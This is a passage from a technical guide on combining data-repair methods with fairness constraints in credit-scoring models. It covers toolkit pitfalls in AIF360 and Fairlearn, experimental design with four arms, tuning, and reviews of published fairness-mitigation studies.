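| New | 0.75 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Original | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the model meets equalised odds by making additional mistakes in both groups, refusing about 38 creditworthy unprivileged applicants and approving about 43 uncreditworthy privileged ones. It still fails demographic parity, which was the purpose of the relabelling. An equally capable learner trained on the original labels could have met the same constraint without any of these errors.

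Which row is worse depends on whether the original labels are correct. If past loan officers misjudged those 150 people, the first model classifies everyone correctly and the apparent gaps come from the faulty labels. The lender should decide which labels to trust and use them for both the loss and the constraint.

Reweighing can conflict with a constraint on error rates even though it doesn't change the labels. In the six-band example, reweighing equalised the selection rates but left true positive rates of 0.53 for the privileged group and 0.77 for the unprivileged group. An equal opportunity constraint would raise approvals for the privileged group or lower them for the unprivileged group, which would bring back part of the gap in selection rates that reweighing had removed.

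A toolkit's default settings can make the two steps conflict without the developer noticing. In version 0.2.3 of AIF360, the adversary in adversarial debiasing receives the true label together with the predictor's output. This corresponds to equalised odds, and the function has no option for changing the criterion. A developer who adds adversarial debiasing after reweighing therefore combines a demographic parity repair with an equalised odds method. Nagireddy and colleagues warn that the constraint and the metric must be compatible when methods are combined. For example, they recommend a demographic parity constraint if the next step uses the disparate impact ratio as its score.

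### Weights that never reach the model

Reweighing changes only the instance weights, so it has no effect if the training step does not use them. AIF360's reweighing function returns a dataset with new weights. An ordinary logistic regression can use these weights, but the developer has to pass them explicitly, as an AIF360 demonstration does. A fairness method added during training may not pass the weights to the model.

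In AIF360 version 0.2.3, reweighing followed by adversarial debiasing is the same as adversarial debiasing alone, apart from random variation, because the adversarial debiasing code never uses the instance weights. It draws training rows at random with equal probability and calculates the predictor's and the adversary's losses as plain averages over each batch. In the current documentation, AIF360's dataset version still lists no weight option, and the training function of the version for the Python library scikit-learn accepts only features and labels.

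The reductions method has the same gap in its interface, although its code passes through more layers. AIF360's dataset version takes the whole dataset, including any weights, but it relies on a scikit-learn version whose training function accepts only features and labels, and which in turn relies on Fairlearn. None of these layers has a documented way for reweighing's weights to affect training.

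Fairlearn's reductions method relabels and reweights samples, so it requires a learner that accepts sample weights. The `sample_weight_name` parameter only tells the method where to put the weights it computes. The name can mislead developers, because the demographic parity constraint loads the features, labels and groups but has no argument for existing row weights.

To combine the two sets of weights correctly, the software would have to multiply each row's error cost by its reweighing weight and then add the fairness adjustment. With multipliers of ±0.1, the results would be:

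| Group | Label | Reductions weight without reweighing | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Favourable | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Privileged | Unfavourable | 1.2 | 1.575 |
| Unprivileged | Favourable | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Unprivileged | Unfavourable | 0.8 | 0.586 |

If the software drops the reweighing weights, it trains on the third column and the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.74 and 0.26. In Fairlearn, developers could replace the default objective, the error rate, with one that includes the weights and leave the constraint unweighted. Resampling the file is easier and still carries the effect of the weights into the model, but the software then measures the constraint on the resampled rows and can miss the real gap.

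### Identical results with and without reweighing

Published results may already contain this fault. Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested combinations of methods on COMPAS and on RisCanvi, a dataset about people released from prison in Catalonia. They used AIF360's dataset format and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Some of their pipelines also included either reject option classification, which changes borderline decisions to favour the unprivileged group, or equalised odds post-processing, which changes some decisions to align the groups' error rates.

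Each row below compares a pipeline with and without reweighing. The gaps are absolute differences in selection rates, and the last column covers the four fairness measures and accuracy on both datasets.

| Pipeline | RisCanvi gap, without and with reweighing | COMPAS gap, without and with reweighing | All ten figures identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing, reject option | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.079, 0.079 | Yes |
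| Adversarial debiasing, equalised odds | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.036, 0.036 | Yes |
| Reductions method, reject option | 0.021, 0.021 | 0.023, 0.023 | Yes |
| Reductions method, equalised odds | 0.009, 0.005 | 0.036, 0.034 | No |
| Reductions method | 0.082, 0.058 | 0.036, 0.033 | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.064, 0.064 | 0.053, 0.061 | No |

Dropped weights would explain the first three rows, because both pipelines in each pair would then train on the same features and labels with the same seeds and produce the same results. If the weights had affected training, thirty figures would be very unlikely to match.

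But if the software always dropped the weights, the pairs in the last three rows should match too, unless the seeds or the random samples used to balance the classes differed between runs. A copying error in the table could also explain the matches. On COMPAS, the disparate impact remover followed by the reductions method has the same five figures with and without reject option classification, even though neither pipeline uses reweighing. The evidence is consistent with the software dropping the weights but doesn't prove that it did.

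Farayola and colleagues attribute the success of one three-step pipeline partly to reweighing, which they say balances the data before the reductions method and equalised odds post-processing are applied. If the weights never reached the learner, the pipeline effectively had only two steps, and the comparison would need to be interpreted differently.

### Scaling and resampling between the steps

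Real pipelines also contain steps that have nothing to do with fairness. Developers rescale features, fill in or drop missing values, select columns and balance the classes. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, studied 37 such pipelines on five datasets. To find the effect of one step, they removed it, retrained the model and compared the two sets of predictions. For each group, they counted the people who gained the favourable prediction because of the step and subtracted those who lost it. Then they calculated

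effect = net gains / group size for the unprivileged group − net gains / group size for the privileged group

An ordinary pipeline step can hide a disparity, which would return if a developer later replaced that step for unrelated reasons. In a German Credit pipeline, 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men lost the favourable prediction after feature selection kept only the highest-scoring features, an effect of about 0.025 in favour of women. The model had a gap of about 0.12 in favour of men without this step and the one that accompanied it, and a gap close to zero with both.

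Sampling methods had the largest effects and increased disparity on three of the four datasets in that comparison. Rescaling usually had little effect, but the same standard scaler had opposite effects in two German Credit pipelines, one using a random forest and the other a nearest-neighbour classifier. Biswas and Rajan did not test repairs together with fairness constraints, so their results show which ordinary steps deserve attention but not how those steps would affect a combined pipeline.

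In the loan file, steps that add or remove rows seem the most dangerous. Rescaling a feature may alter the model's decisions, but the constraint applies to those decisions and can compensate. Resampling also changes the counts that the repair balanced and the constraint uses. Suppose that after reweighing, a developer balances the classes by adding 100 random copies of rows with the favourable label. About 67 copies will come from the privileged group and 33 from the unprivileged group, because the file has 300 privileged and 150 unprivileged rows with that label.

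If every copy keeps its original weight, each group gains 50 weighted favourable rows and the rates stay equal, at 0.50. If the software gives each copy a weight of 1, the rates become 0.51 and 0.48, which brings back a label gap of 0.03. Dropping incomplete rows can create a larger gap. Suppose the lender relabels the file so that each group has 225 favourable labels, then removes 50 incomplete rows, all from unprivileged applicants with the favourable label. That group's favourable rate falls from 0.45 to 175 / 450, or 0.39.

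Resampling inside the learner causes another problem for the reductions method, which calculates one weight for each row it sends to the learner. If the learner then adds or removes rows, the weights no longer match the rows, and training typically stops with an error. Replacing rows without changing their number is worse, because training continues with weights attached to the wrong people. The developer should resample first, then calculate the repair weights, and then start the constrained training.

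### Checks for each fault

Most of these faults produce no error message, but a few simple checks can find them. The lender needs to keep an untouched copy of the original file and a set of held-out records with their original groups and labels. If the repair changes features, the lender needs to apply the same repair to the held-out features.

1. To find out whether the weights reach the model, set the weight of every unprivileged row with the unfavourable label to zero. Loosen the constraint so that it cannot interfere, then retrain with the same seed. If the model has the group as an input, it should now approve almost everyone in that group. Unchanged predictions mean that the software is ignoring the weights. Doubling every weight would be a poor test, because it leaves the balance between errors unchanged.
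2. To catch damage from ordinary steps, recalculate the favourable-label rates immediately before training, with weights if the repair uses them. In the repaired loan file, both rates should be 0.45. Then remove each intermediate step in turn and compare the decisions by group. This needs several seeds, because Biswas and Rajan found unstable results on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records.
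3. To detect redundancy, train on the repaired file with and without the constraint and compare individual decisions. If they are the same, measure the gap on the original, unweighted rows. In the credit-check example, a gap of 0 there means that the repair was enough, and a gap of 0.18 means that the software measured the constraint on the wrong data.
4. To detect overcorrection, record the gap with its sign after each fairness step and again after any change to the threshold. Farayola and colleagues converted their gaps to absolute values, which makes −0.36 look the same as 0.36.
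5. To find conflicting targets, calculate the true and false positive rates against both the original and the repaired labels. In the relabelled loan file, a perfect score on the new labels would appear next to true positive rates of 0.75 and 1.00 on the original ones.

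## How to test a combination against each method alone

Even when both steps work as intended, a lender may need only one of them. To find out, it should train four versions of the model, usually called arms: one with no intervention, one with data repair only, one with a fairness constraint only, and one with both. Without the two single-method arms, the lender can't tell whether an improvement came from the combination or from one of its parts.

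The arms should differ only in their fairness steps, so they need the same type of model, the same training and test records, and equal tuning effort. The lender should also split the file into training and test sets before repairing it. Relabeling first would change some test labels, and resampling first could put copies of one applicant in both sets. If the repair transforms features, the lender should fit the transformation on the training records only.

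### The interaction contrast

Researchers who study two treatments together often calculate an interaction contrast. For the gap in selection rates, it is

interaction = (both − repair only) − (constraint only − none)

The first bracket is the effect of adding the constraint to repaired data, and the second is its effect on the original data. A negative result means that the constraint reduces the gap more after repair. Here are two invented cases with absolute gaps:

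| Case | None | Repair only | Constraint only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.09 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

In case A, the combination has the smallest gap, but the interaction is unfavourable. Repair alone removes 0.12 and the constraint alone removes 0.14, which together exceed the original gap of 0.18. An absolute gap can't fall below zero, so even a perfect combination would have an interaction of +0.08. In case B, the interaction is favourable only because repair alone did harm, and the constraint alone is still better than the combination.

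Signed gaps can fall below zero, but using them doesn't solve the problem, because a gap of −0.36 is no better than a gap of 0. The interaction can help explain how the steps affect each other, but not which arm is best.

For that, the lender needs to compare the combination with the better of the two single methods, each at its best setting. It first fixes a limit, such as a gap of 0.10. In each arm, it picks the most accurate setting that meets the limit, and then it calculates

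advantage = accuracy of both − accuracy of the better single method

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten single methods in this way, reporting the best performance each achieves under several limits. Some methods have no result under the strictest limits because none of their settings met those limits. This was common for data repair.

### Choices that change the verdict

The choice of test labels can change which method scores best. A model that perfectly reproduces the new labels in the relabelled loan file is 100% accurate on those labels but 85% accurate on the original ones. All four arms therefore need the same test labels, which should be the original ones unless the lender has more reliable labels.

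Defrance and colleagues tested how much the choice of test labels matters, using a dataset of 856 school pupils. It contains both the pupils' actual results and human judges' predictions of those results, which are probably more biased. They trained models on the human predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on those predictions, as usual, but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on the human predictions did worse on the actual results. This is one small dataset, but it shows that ranking methods by their accuracy on biased labels can put them in the wrong order.

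The choice between signed and absolute gaps also affects averages over several test sets. Gaps of 0.05 and −0.05 average to zero if signed and to 0.05 if absolute. Absolute gaps also make a fair model look unfair on small test sets. With 150 test applicants per group and a selection rate of 0.45, a model with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 0.05 by chance. The lender should record signed gaps for each test set and calculate absolute averages separately.

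A combination can also win on one fairness metric and lose on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. The methods significantly improved fairness in 24% to 59% of cases, depending on the metric. In experiments on four datasets in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), existing interventions mostly moved unfairness from one metric to another. The lender should therefore choose its main metric before seeing any results, and report the others too.

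Even a single fairness metric can be manipulated. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data and varied only the evaluation. They could compare racial groups separately or as majority and minority, keep or drop the smallest groups, and use any of seven sets of test records. These options give 28 ways to score the same model, and the fairness scores differed widely. They warn that someone could choose an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair, and recommend calculating the score for every reasonable combination of choices.

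Results can also depend on whether a test measures decisions or scores. Defrance and colleagues tested a post-processing method that sets a separate threshold for each group. Its yes-or-no decisions for two groups were about as accurate as the unmodified model's, at roughly 79%, but the ranking quality of its scores was about 70%, compared with 81% for the unmodified model. A lender should test decisions if it makes them automatically, and scores if it passes those to loan officers.

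Results at default settings may not hold after tuning. Chen and colleagues left their logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest models at the software's defaults. If the default repair is too weak and the default constraint is about right, the combination may beat repair alone only because the repair wasn't tuned.

### Tuning both strengths together

A lender that combines the disparate impact remover with the reductions method should tune the repair level λ and the limit ε together, because the best value of one can depend on the other. If it tuned the repair first, it might choose full repair and never find out that half repair with a moderate constraint was more accurate.

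A simple approach is to try every combination on a grid. For example, five repair levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and five constraint settings (none, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01) give 25 models. One has no intervention, four have repair only, four have a constraint only and 16 have both. The grid contains all four arms, but the combination gets four times as many attempts as either single method. To equalise the effort, the lender could try 16 repair levels without a constraint and 16 constraint settings without repair.

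Some repairs have no adjustable strength. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles*, list no strength setting for AIF360's reweighing, but a developer can easily add one by mixing the weights with 1:

adjusted weight = (1 − λ) + λ × reweighing weight

With λ = 0.5, the four weights for the loan file become 0.875, 1.19, 1.25 and 0.89. The weighted favourable rates are 0.525 and 0.375, halving the label gap to 0.15.

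### Building a Pareto front

After training, the lender measures each model's errors and gap on validation records, which it keeps separate from the training and test data. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The table gives invented results for seven models on 200 validation applicants, 100 from each group.

| Model | λ | ε | Errors | Absolute gap | On the front? |
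|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | none | 40 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Half repair | 0.5 | none | 42 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Full repair | 1 | none | 48 | 0.05 | No |
| Loose constraint | 0 | 0.05 | 44 | 0.09 | No |
| Tight constraint | 0 | 0.01 | 47 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Half repair, loose constraint | 0.5 | 0.05 | 43 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Full repair, tight constraint | 1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.02 | No |

The tight constraint has fewer errors and a smaller gap than full repair. Half repair with the loose constraint beats the loose constraint alone, and it is the most accurate model with a gap of at most 0.10. If the lender needed a gap of 0.02, the constraint alone would be the best choice. A combination can therefore be worth using at one limit and not at another.

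But the evidence for the combination here is very weak. The combination made one fewer error than the loose constraint, and its gap was 0.01 smaller, which is equivalent to one decision. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error of a gap is about 0.07.

### Luck and the held-out set

The more models a lender tries, the more likely it is that one will score best by luck. Suppose repair and constraints made no real difference, and all the models on the 25-cell grid were equally good. The best result among the 24 models with an intervention would still come from a combination two times in three, because 16 of the 24 are combinations. If the lender tried 16 models in each arm, each arm would have a one-in-three chance of producing the best result.

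The lender can guard against this by testing on records it hasn't used for training or tuning. It might split its 1,000 applicants into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. It tunes each arm on the validation records, fixes its choices, and only then looks at the test results. A model that did well on the validation records by luck loses that advantage on the test records.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) show the effect on German Credit data in *Mind the Gap*, although their objectives were precision and recall instead of accuracy and fairness. They tuned a random forest by trying random settings and measured how much of the trade-off space the front covered. As the number of attempts increased from 200 to 500, coverage on the validation records rose from 0.643 to 0.656. On the test records, a cautious estimate of coverage, based on the chosen models that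 did worst there, fell from 0.606 to 0.572.

Feurer and colleagues also warn against using the test results to remove models that dropped off the front. This overstates performance, because the lender could have picked one of those models before seeing the test results. It also rewards submitting as many models as possible. The lender should instead report the test results of every model it chose on the validation records. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a stricter approach that uses statistical tests to choose settings with guarantees.

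Automated search makes a held-out set even more important because it tries many models. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) adapts automated model selection to fairness repair, and *FairRF* (2026) searches for models that balance several objectives. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a genetic search over ordinary preparation steps such as scaling and resampling.

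The results of such a search depend on how it scores models. The formula of Voria and colleagues penalises each model by the sum of three disparity measures, one of which is the disparate impact ratio. This ratio is 1 at parity, so the formula as written gives a model with equal selection rates a penalty of at least 1. The credit-check model, with a gap of 0.18, equal true positive rates and a ratio of 0.68, gets a smaller penalty of 0.86. Replacing the ratio with its distance from 1 would fix this.

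### Instability across splits

One division of the data into training and test records is not enough, because fairness results can change a lot from one split to another. Feffer and colleagues tested mitigation methods on 13 datasets with five rounds of three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the data serves once as the test set. They kept the mix of groups and labels similar in every part. Their measure of volatility is the standard deviation of the disparate impact ratio, rescaled within each dataset and then averaged:

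| Method | Volatility |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.163 |
| Pre-processing | 0.350 |
| In-processing | 0.379 |
| Post-processing | 0.213 |

The rescaling sets the lowest volatility in each dataset to 0, so the figures can be used to rank the methods but not to calculate how many times more volatile one was than another. Data repair and fairness constraints both made the ratio more volatile than no mitigation did. Bagging, which trains many models on random parts of the data and combines their predictions, reduced volatility to 0.177 for pre-processing but only to 0.329 for in-processing. The experiment did not combine repair with a constraint, so a lender would have to run its own test to measure the volatility of the combination.

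In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained random forests on 101 resamples of the COMPAS training data and compared their predictions for the same test records. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the models split about evenly, so the decision depended on which sample the model was trained on. Cooper and colleagues also found that most common benchmarks were close to fair before any intervention once they accounted for this arbitrariness. The lender should therefore check that the gap in the arm with no intervention is clearly larger than the noise, because otherwise the other arms have nothing to correct.

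The lender should repeat the comparison on many random splits, running all four arms on each, and subtract the better single method's result from the combination's within each split. This removes much of the variation that affects both. Chen and colleagues used 50 splits, but their significance test treats the two sets of results as unrelated rather than paired. Because repeated splits reuse the same applicants, 50 splits of 1,000 people contain much less information than 50 separate files, and an ordinary standard error across splits will usually be too small.

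### The Fairea baseline

A model can always become fairer by making more mistakes, so *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets a minimum standard for a useful trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The method replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the most common label in the data, repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and draws a line through the results. A mitigation method that loses accuracy should at least do better than this line.

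In the credit-check example, the original model is 80% accurate and has a gap of 0.18. Most applicants in the loan file have the unfavourable label, so Fairea replaces predictions with refusals:

| Predictions replaced | Expected accuracy | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 55% | 0 |

The randomised classifier from the reductions method had no gap and made about 264 errors per 1,000 applicants, so it was about 74% accurate. The baseline was only 55% accurate at the same gap. A method that increases both accuracy and fairness counts as a win on both, and one that reduces both counts as a loss on both. Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found poor results in 49% of cases: 15% had a worse trade-off than the baseline, and 34% were a loss on both.

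Fairea can identify a bad combination, but a combination that passes may still be unnecessary. A model with no gap and 60% accuracy would pass even if one of the single methods reached 74%. The lender should therefore compare the combination with the better single method, as well as plotting all four arms against the baseline.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two common errors in comparisons of fairness methods: comparing methods that meet a constraint to different degrees, and comparing methods built on models of different quality. If model quality differs, a combination might outperform each method alone because its underlying model predicts better, for example after more tuning, rather than because it corrects disparity more efficiently.

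To "unprocess" a model trained for fairness, a researcher takes its scores and sets the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy estimates how accurate the underlying model would be without the constraint. The researcher can then set new thresholds on the best model to reach any chosen level of disparity, and compare methods at that level.

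In the six-band example, reweighing plus fixed multipliers made 372 errors, compared with 270 for ordinary training. If the combined model's scores still rank the bands correctly, changing its thresholds reduces its errors to 270. In that case, its scores are as good as the ordinary model's, and its thresholds cause all 102 extra errors.

Cruz and Hardt trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets. In the main experiments, they tested 20 pairings of a learning algorithm with a fairness method or with none, using 50 random settings per pairing on each dataset. They then took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and varied its thresholds by group. The resulting trade-offs between accuracy and equalised odds matched or beat those of every other model, within the margin of error.

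This suggests adding a fifth arm to the lender's test, an accurate model with a separate threshold for each group. If a combination can't beat that, the lender has little reason to use it, unless the law forbids using group membership in individual decisions. The results don't settle whether repair and constraints work well together, because none of the 20 pairings included both, and they cover only tabular data and equalised odds. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate underlying model was developed with a fairness method, so these methods may sometimes improve the scores themselves.

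### Choosing the data

Much of the evidence about fairness methods comes from the Adult data, also called Census Income. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it and traced it to a 1994 census survey. The dataset's income threshold of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be very accurate for those two groups by predicting a low income for almost everyone in them. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% for women.

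Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes and varied the income threshold. They tested a data repair method, the reductions method and a post-processing method. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A combination that loses little accuracy on Adult might lose a lot on a slightly different version of the same task.

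Cruz and Hardt avoided two other standard datasets: COMPAS because of errors in how its data was collected, and German Credit because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975 and does not record sex reliably. A small dataset is a problem because the arms often differ in accuracy by only a percentage point or two. If two arms make different predictions for 10% of applicants, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points with 200 test records. Reducing it to half a point would take 4,000.

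As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from a much larger US census survey. The national figures for 2018 are:

| Task | What the model predicts | Records |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year earlier | 620,937 |
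| ACSEmployment | Employment | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 |

Researchers can also build each task for a single state and year, which is useful because the same method can have very different effects in different places. A repair method reduced the gap in selection rates by 10 percentage points in some states and hardly changed it in others. If a combination does best in one state, researchers should therefore repeat the four-arm test in several others. The data covers only the United States, and none of the tasks is about lending. For lending, Cooper and colleagues provide a package that makes US home mortgage records easier to use.

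The old benchmarks remain popular. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS, and *FairlyUncertain* (2024) kept Adult only for comparison with earlier work. Newer studies often use both older and newer data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests its method on 120 tasks from the newer census data and 12 from older benchmarks. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, along with a generator that produces artificial data with controlled bias. Artificial data is especially useful for testing repairs because the researcher can know which labels are wrong.

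## What the experiments found

Researchers have tested data repair and in-processing together since at least 2020, but few have compared the combination with each method alone and with neither, using comparable tuning for all four. Direct evidence comes mainly from experiments on tabular data. Work on images, text and language models covers only parts of the question.

### Removing records, then tuning the model

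Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, describe their method as the first to combine pre-processing with in-processing. Its first step deletes what they call ambiguous training records:

1. Split the training records by group and train a separate logistic regression on each part.
2. Use both models to predict the label of every training record.
3. Delete the records on which the two predictions differ.

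Across five datasets, this removed between 1.7% of the records (credit card customers in Taiwan, grouped by sex) and 15.6% (COMPAS, grouped by sex).

The two models use only the features, so a record's own label does not directly affect whether Fairway deletes it. Suppose past loan officers approved privileged applicants with short credit histories and refused similar unprivileged ones. The two models give different predictions for everyone with a short history, so Fairway deletes all of their records, including those with correct labels. The final model then has to make predictions for such applicants with none in its training data. In the credit-check example, both models predict approval for everyone who passes and refusal for everyone who fails, so Fairway deletes no records and the gap stays at 0.18.

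To check the deletions, Chakraborty and colleagues switched each person's group and counted how many predictions changed, both before and after deleting records. Far fewer changed after the deletions. The check is partly circular, because the second count used only the remaining records, and they had already deleted those on which the group models disagreed.

Fairway's second step searches for better settings for the final logistic regression, such as the strength of its penalty on large weights. The search tests a few settings on validation records and trains decision trees to predict how untested settings would score. It then tests the most promising one and repeats. It looks for settings that give a high true positive rate, a low false positive rate and low values on two fairness measures.

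Every training run in this search still minimises the ordinary loss, and disparity affects only which finished models the search keeps, so the search is not a fairness constraint. It cannot find a model with a small gap if no setting produces one. In the credit-check example, every setting leads to a model that approves only those who pass, approves everyone or approves nobody.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared deletion alone, the search alone and both together with an ordinary model, using medians over ten random splits. Deletion alone reduced disparity more than the search alone, but the search was as good or better on true and false positive rates. Using both together beat either one alone in most cases, and gave the best result on all four measures on the Taiwanese credit data. The results are shown in bar charts without printed values, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

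The ablation did not include reweighing, which appears in a separate comparison with earlier methods. The table shows the absolute gap in true positive rates.

| Data and protected attribute | No intervention | Reweighing alone | Fairway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adult, race | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
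| German Credit, sex | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Reweighing had a smaller gap in true positive rates than Fairway in four of the five cases and tied in the fifth. For race on COMPAS, Fairway left a larger gap than no intervention did. The tie was on Adult, but Fairway identified only 24% of high earners there, compared with 41% after reweighing and 42% with no intervention. Fairway had lower false positive rates than reweighing in four of the five cases. Chakraborty and colleagues count three significant wins out of five against earlier methods on the gap in true positive rates, but in their printed figures Fairway never beats reweighing on that measure.

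On the second fairness measure, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, Fairway and reweighing each did better twice, and they tied once. This average can be misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For sex on COMPAS, the average was 0.06 before any intervention, although the gap in true positive rates was 0.32.

An independent comparison of 17 methods by Chen and colleagues supports a similar reading. Fairway had the best average rank for accuracy, at 2, compared with 4 for reweighing, but it ranked worse on the gap in selection rates, at 10 compared with 5. Reweighing also beat the Fairea baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases, more than any other method. Any new combination therefore has to compete with reweighing, which is a single, very simple step.

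### Counting the interventions

Ghai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine methods individually and in 50 combinations, each with at most one method per stage. The two data repair methods were optimised pre-processing and the disparate impact remover. The four in-processing methods were the prejudice remover, both versions of the reductions method, and the Gerry Fair classifier, which trains a model through a game between a learner and an auditor. The other three were post-processing methods.

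The researchers ran these pipelines and an unmodified model on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank took out a term deposit. All the models were logistic regressions or compatible linear models. The researchers used each method's default settings and averaged the results over three random splits.

On average, group disparity fell as the number of interventions increased. The gap in selection rates was 12 percentage points with no intervention and 5 with two. The share of group fairness measures within 0.01 of parity rose from 2% with no intervention to 12% with three. Accuracy also fell steadily with more interventions, as did the F1 score, which combines a model's precision with its true positive rate.

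The evidence that two interventions beat one is less clear in the direct comparisons. One intervention had the better average fairness score in 44% of them, so two had the better score in 56% if there were no ties. That is 20 of 36 comparisons (nine fairness measures on each of four datasets), and a fair coin would land heads at least 20 times in 36 tosses about 31% of the time. The nine measures are also related, so the comparisons provide less information than 36 independent tosses would. Three interventions beat two in only half the comparisons, and they did worse on accuracy or F1 in three-quarters of them.

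Grouping the results by number of interventions cannot show whether data repair and a fairness constraint work well together, because only 8 of the 26 two-step pipelines combine the two. Another 12 combine in-processing with post-processing, and 6 combine data repair with post-processing.

The mix of methods also changes with the number of interventions. Optimised pre-processing is one of the nine single methods, but it appears in 7 of the 26 two-step pipelines and 12 of the 24 three-step ones. If it always produced a gap of 0.05, every other method produced 0.15, and a combination was only as good as its best part, the average gap would still fall from about 0.14 with one intervention to 0.12 with two and 0.10 with three. The decline would come entirely from using the best method more often, not from any benefit of combining methods.

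Ghai and colleagues also argue from correlations. Among models with no intervention, those with higher F1 scores tended to have larger gaps in selection rates (a correlation of 0.68). With two interventions, the correlation was 0.11. They interpret the decline as evidence that combining interventions can reduce bias without sacrificing too much performance. However, the models with no intervention differed only in their dataset and random split, so the 0.68 mostly reflects differences between datasets and does not measure how much performance a developer loses by adding a fairness method.

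### How the eight pairs ranked

The rankings of individual pipelines are more useful here. Ghai and colleagues list the ten best and ten worst of the 60 pipelines on each measure. In the table, rank 1 is best, and "middle" means a rank from 11 to 50.

| Repair | In-processing method | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pre-processing | Reductions, randomised | 3 | Middle | Middle |
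| Optimised pre-processing | Reductions, grid search | Middle | Middle | 9 |
| Optimised pre-processing | Gerry Fair | Middle | Middle | 55 |
| Optimised pre-processing | Prejudice remover | Middle | 60 | 51 |
| Disparate impact remover | Reductions, randomised | Middle | 5 | 4 |
| Disparate impact remover | Reductions, grid search | Middle | 6 | 3 |
| Disparate impact remover | Gerry Fair | 7 | 54 | 56 |
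| Disparate impact remover | Prejudice remover | Middle | Middle | Middle |

No single method reached the top ten for the gap in selection rates. Two pairs in the top ten therefore had smaller average gaps than either of their methods alone: optimised pre-processing with the randomised reductions method, and the disparate impact remover with Gerry Fair. This is the study's best evidence for combining repair with a constraint.

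The pair with Gerry Fair was among the least accurate pipelines. The other pair was not among the ten least accurate, but it had the largest gap in false omission rates (the share of people given the unfavourable prediction who actually had the favourable label). Optimised pre-processing followed by the prejudice remover had the smallest gap in false omission rates but the lowest accuracy of all 60 pipelines.

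The ranks do not show how large the differences were, and three splits are too few to separate pipelines with similar results. Ghai and colleagues had trouble running optimised pre-processing on Bank Marketing. If that method's averages leave out the dataset, the ranks of half the pairs are not strictly comparable with the others. The experiments also used default settings, so a single method could have reached a smaller gap with a tighter limit, and the pairs might have won only because they applied more correction in total.

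### Adding a constraint after reweighing

Nagireddy and colleagues measured disparity after every step, which makes it easier to see what the constraint adds. They used seven datasets, including US mortgage applications, Mexican household poverty and bank account ownership in Africa. Some datasets had two protected attributes, giving ten tasks. They trained six types of model on each task and mostly reported results for XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence.

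Two of their nine pipelines started with reweighing and continued with one version of the reductions method. The effect of the second step depended on the disparate impact ratio before and after the repair:

| Ratio before repair | Ratio after repair | Effect of adding the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Improved, but below 0.8 | No improvement |
| Below 0.6 | Above 0.8, typically close to 1 | Often a substantial disparity against the privileged group |
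| Above 0.6 | Usually fairer than before | Typically little change |

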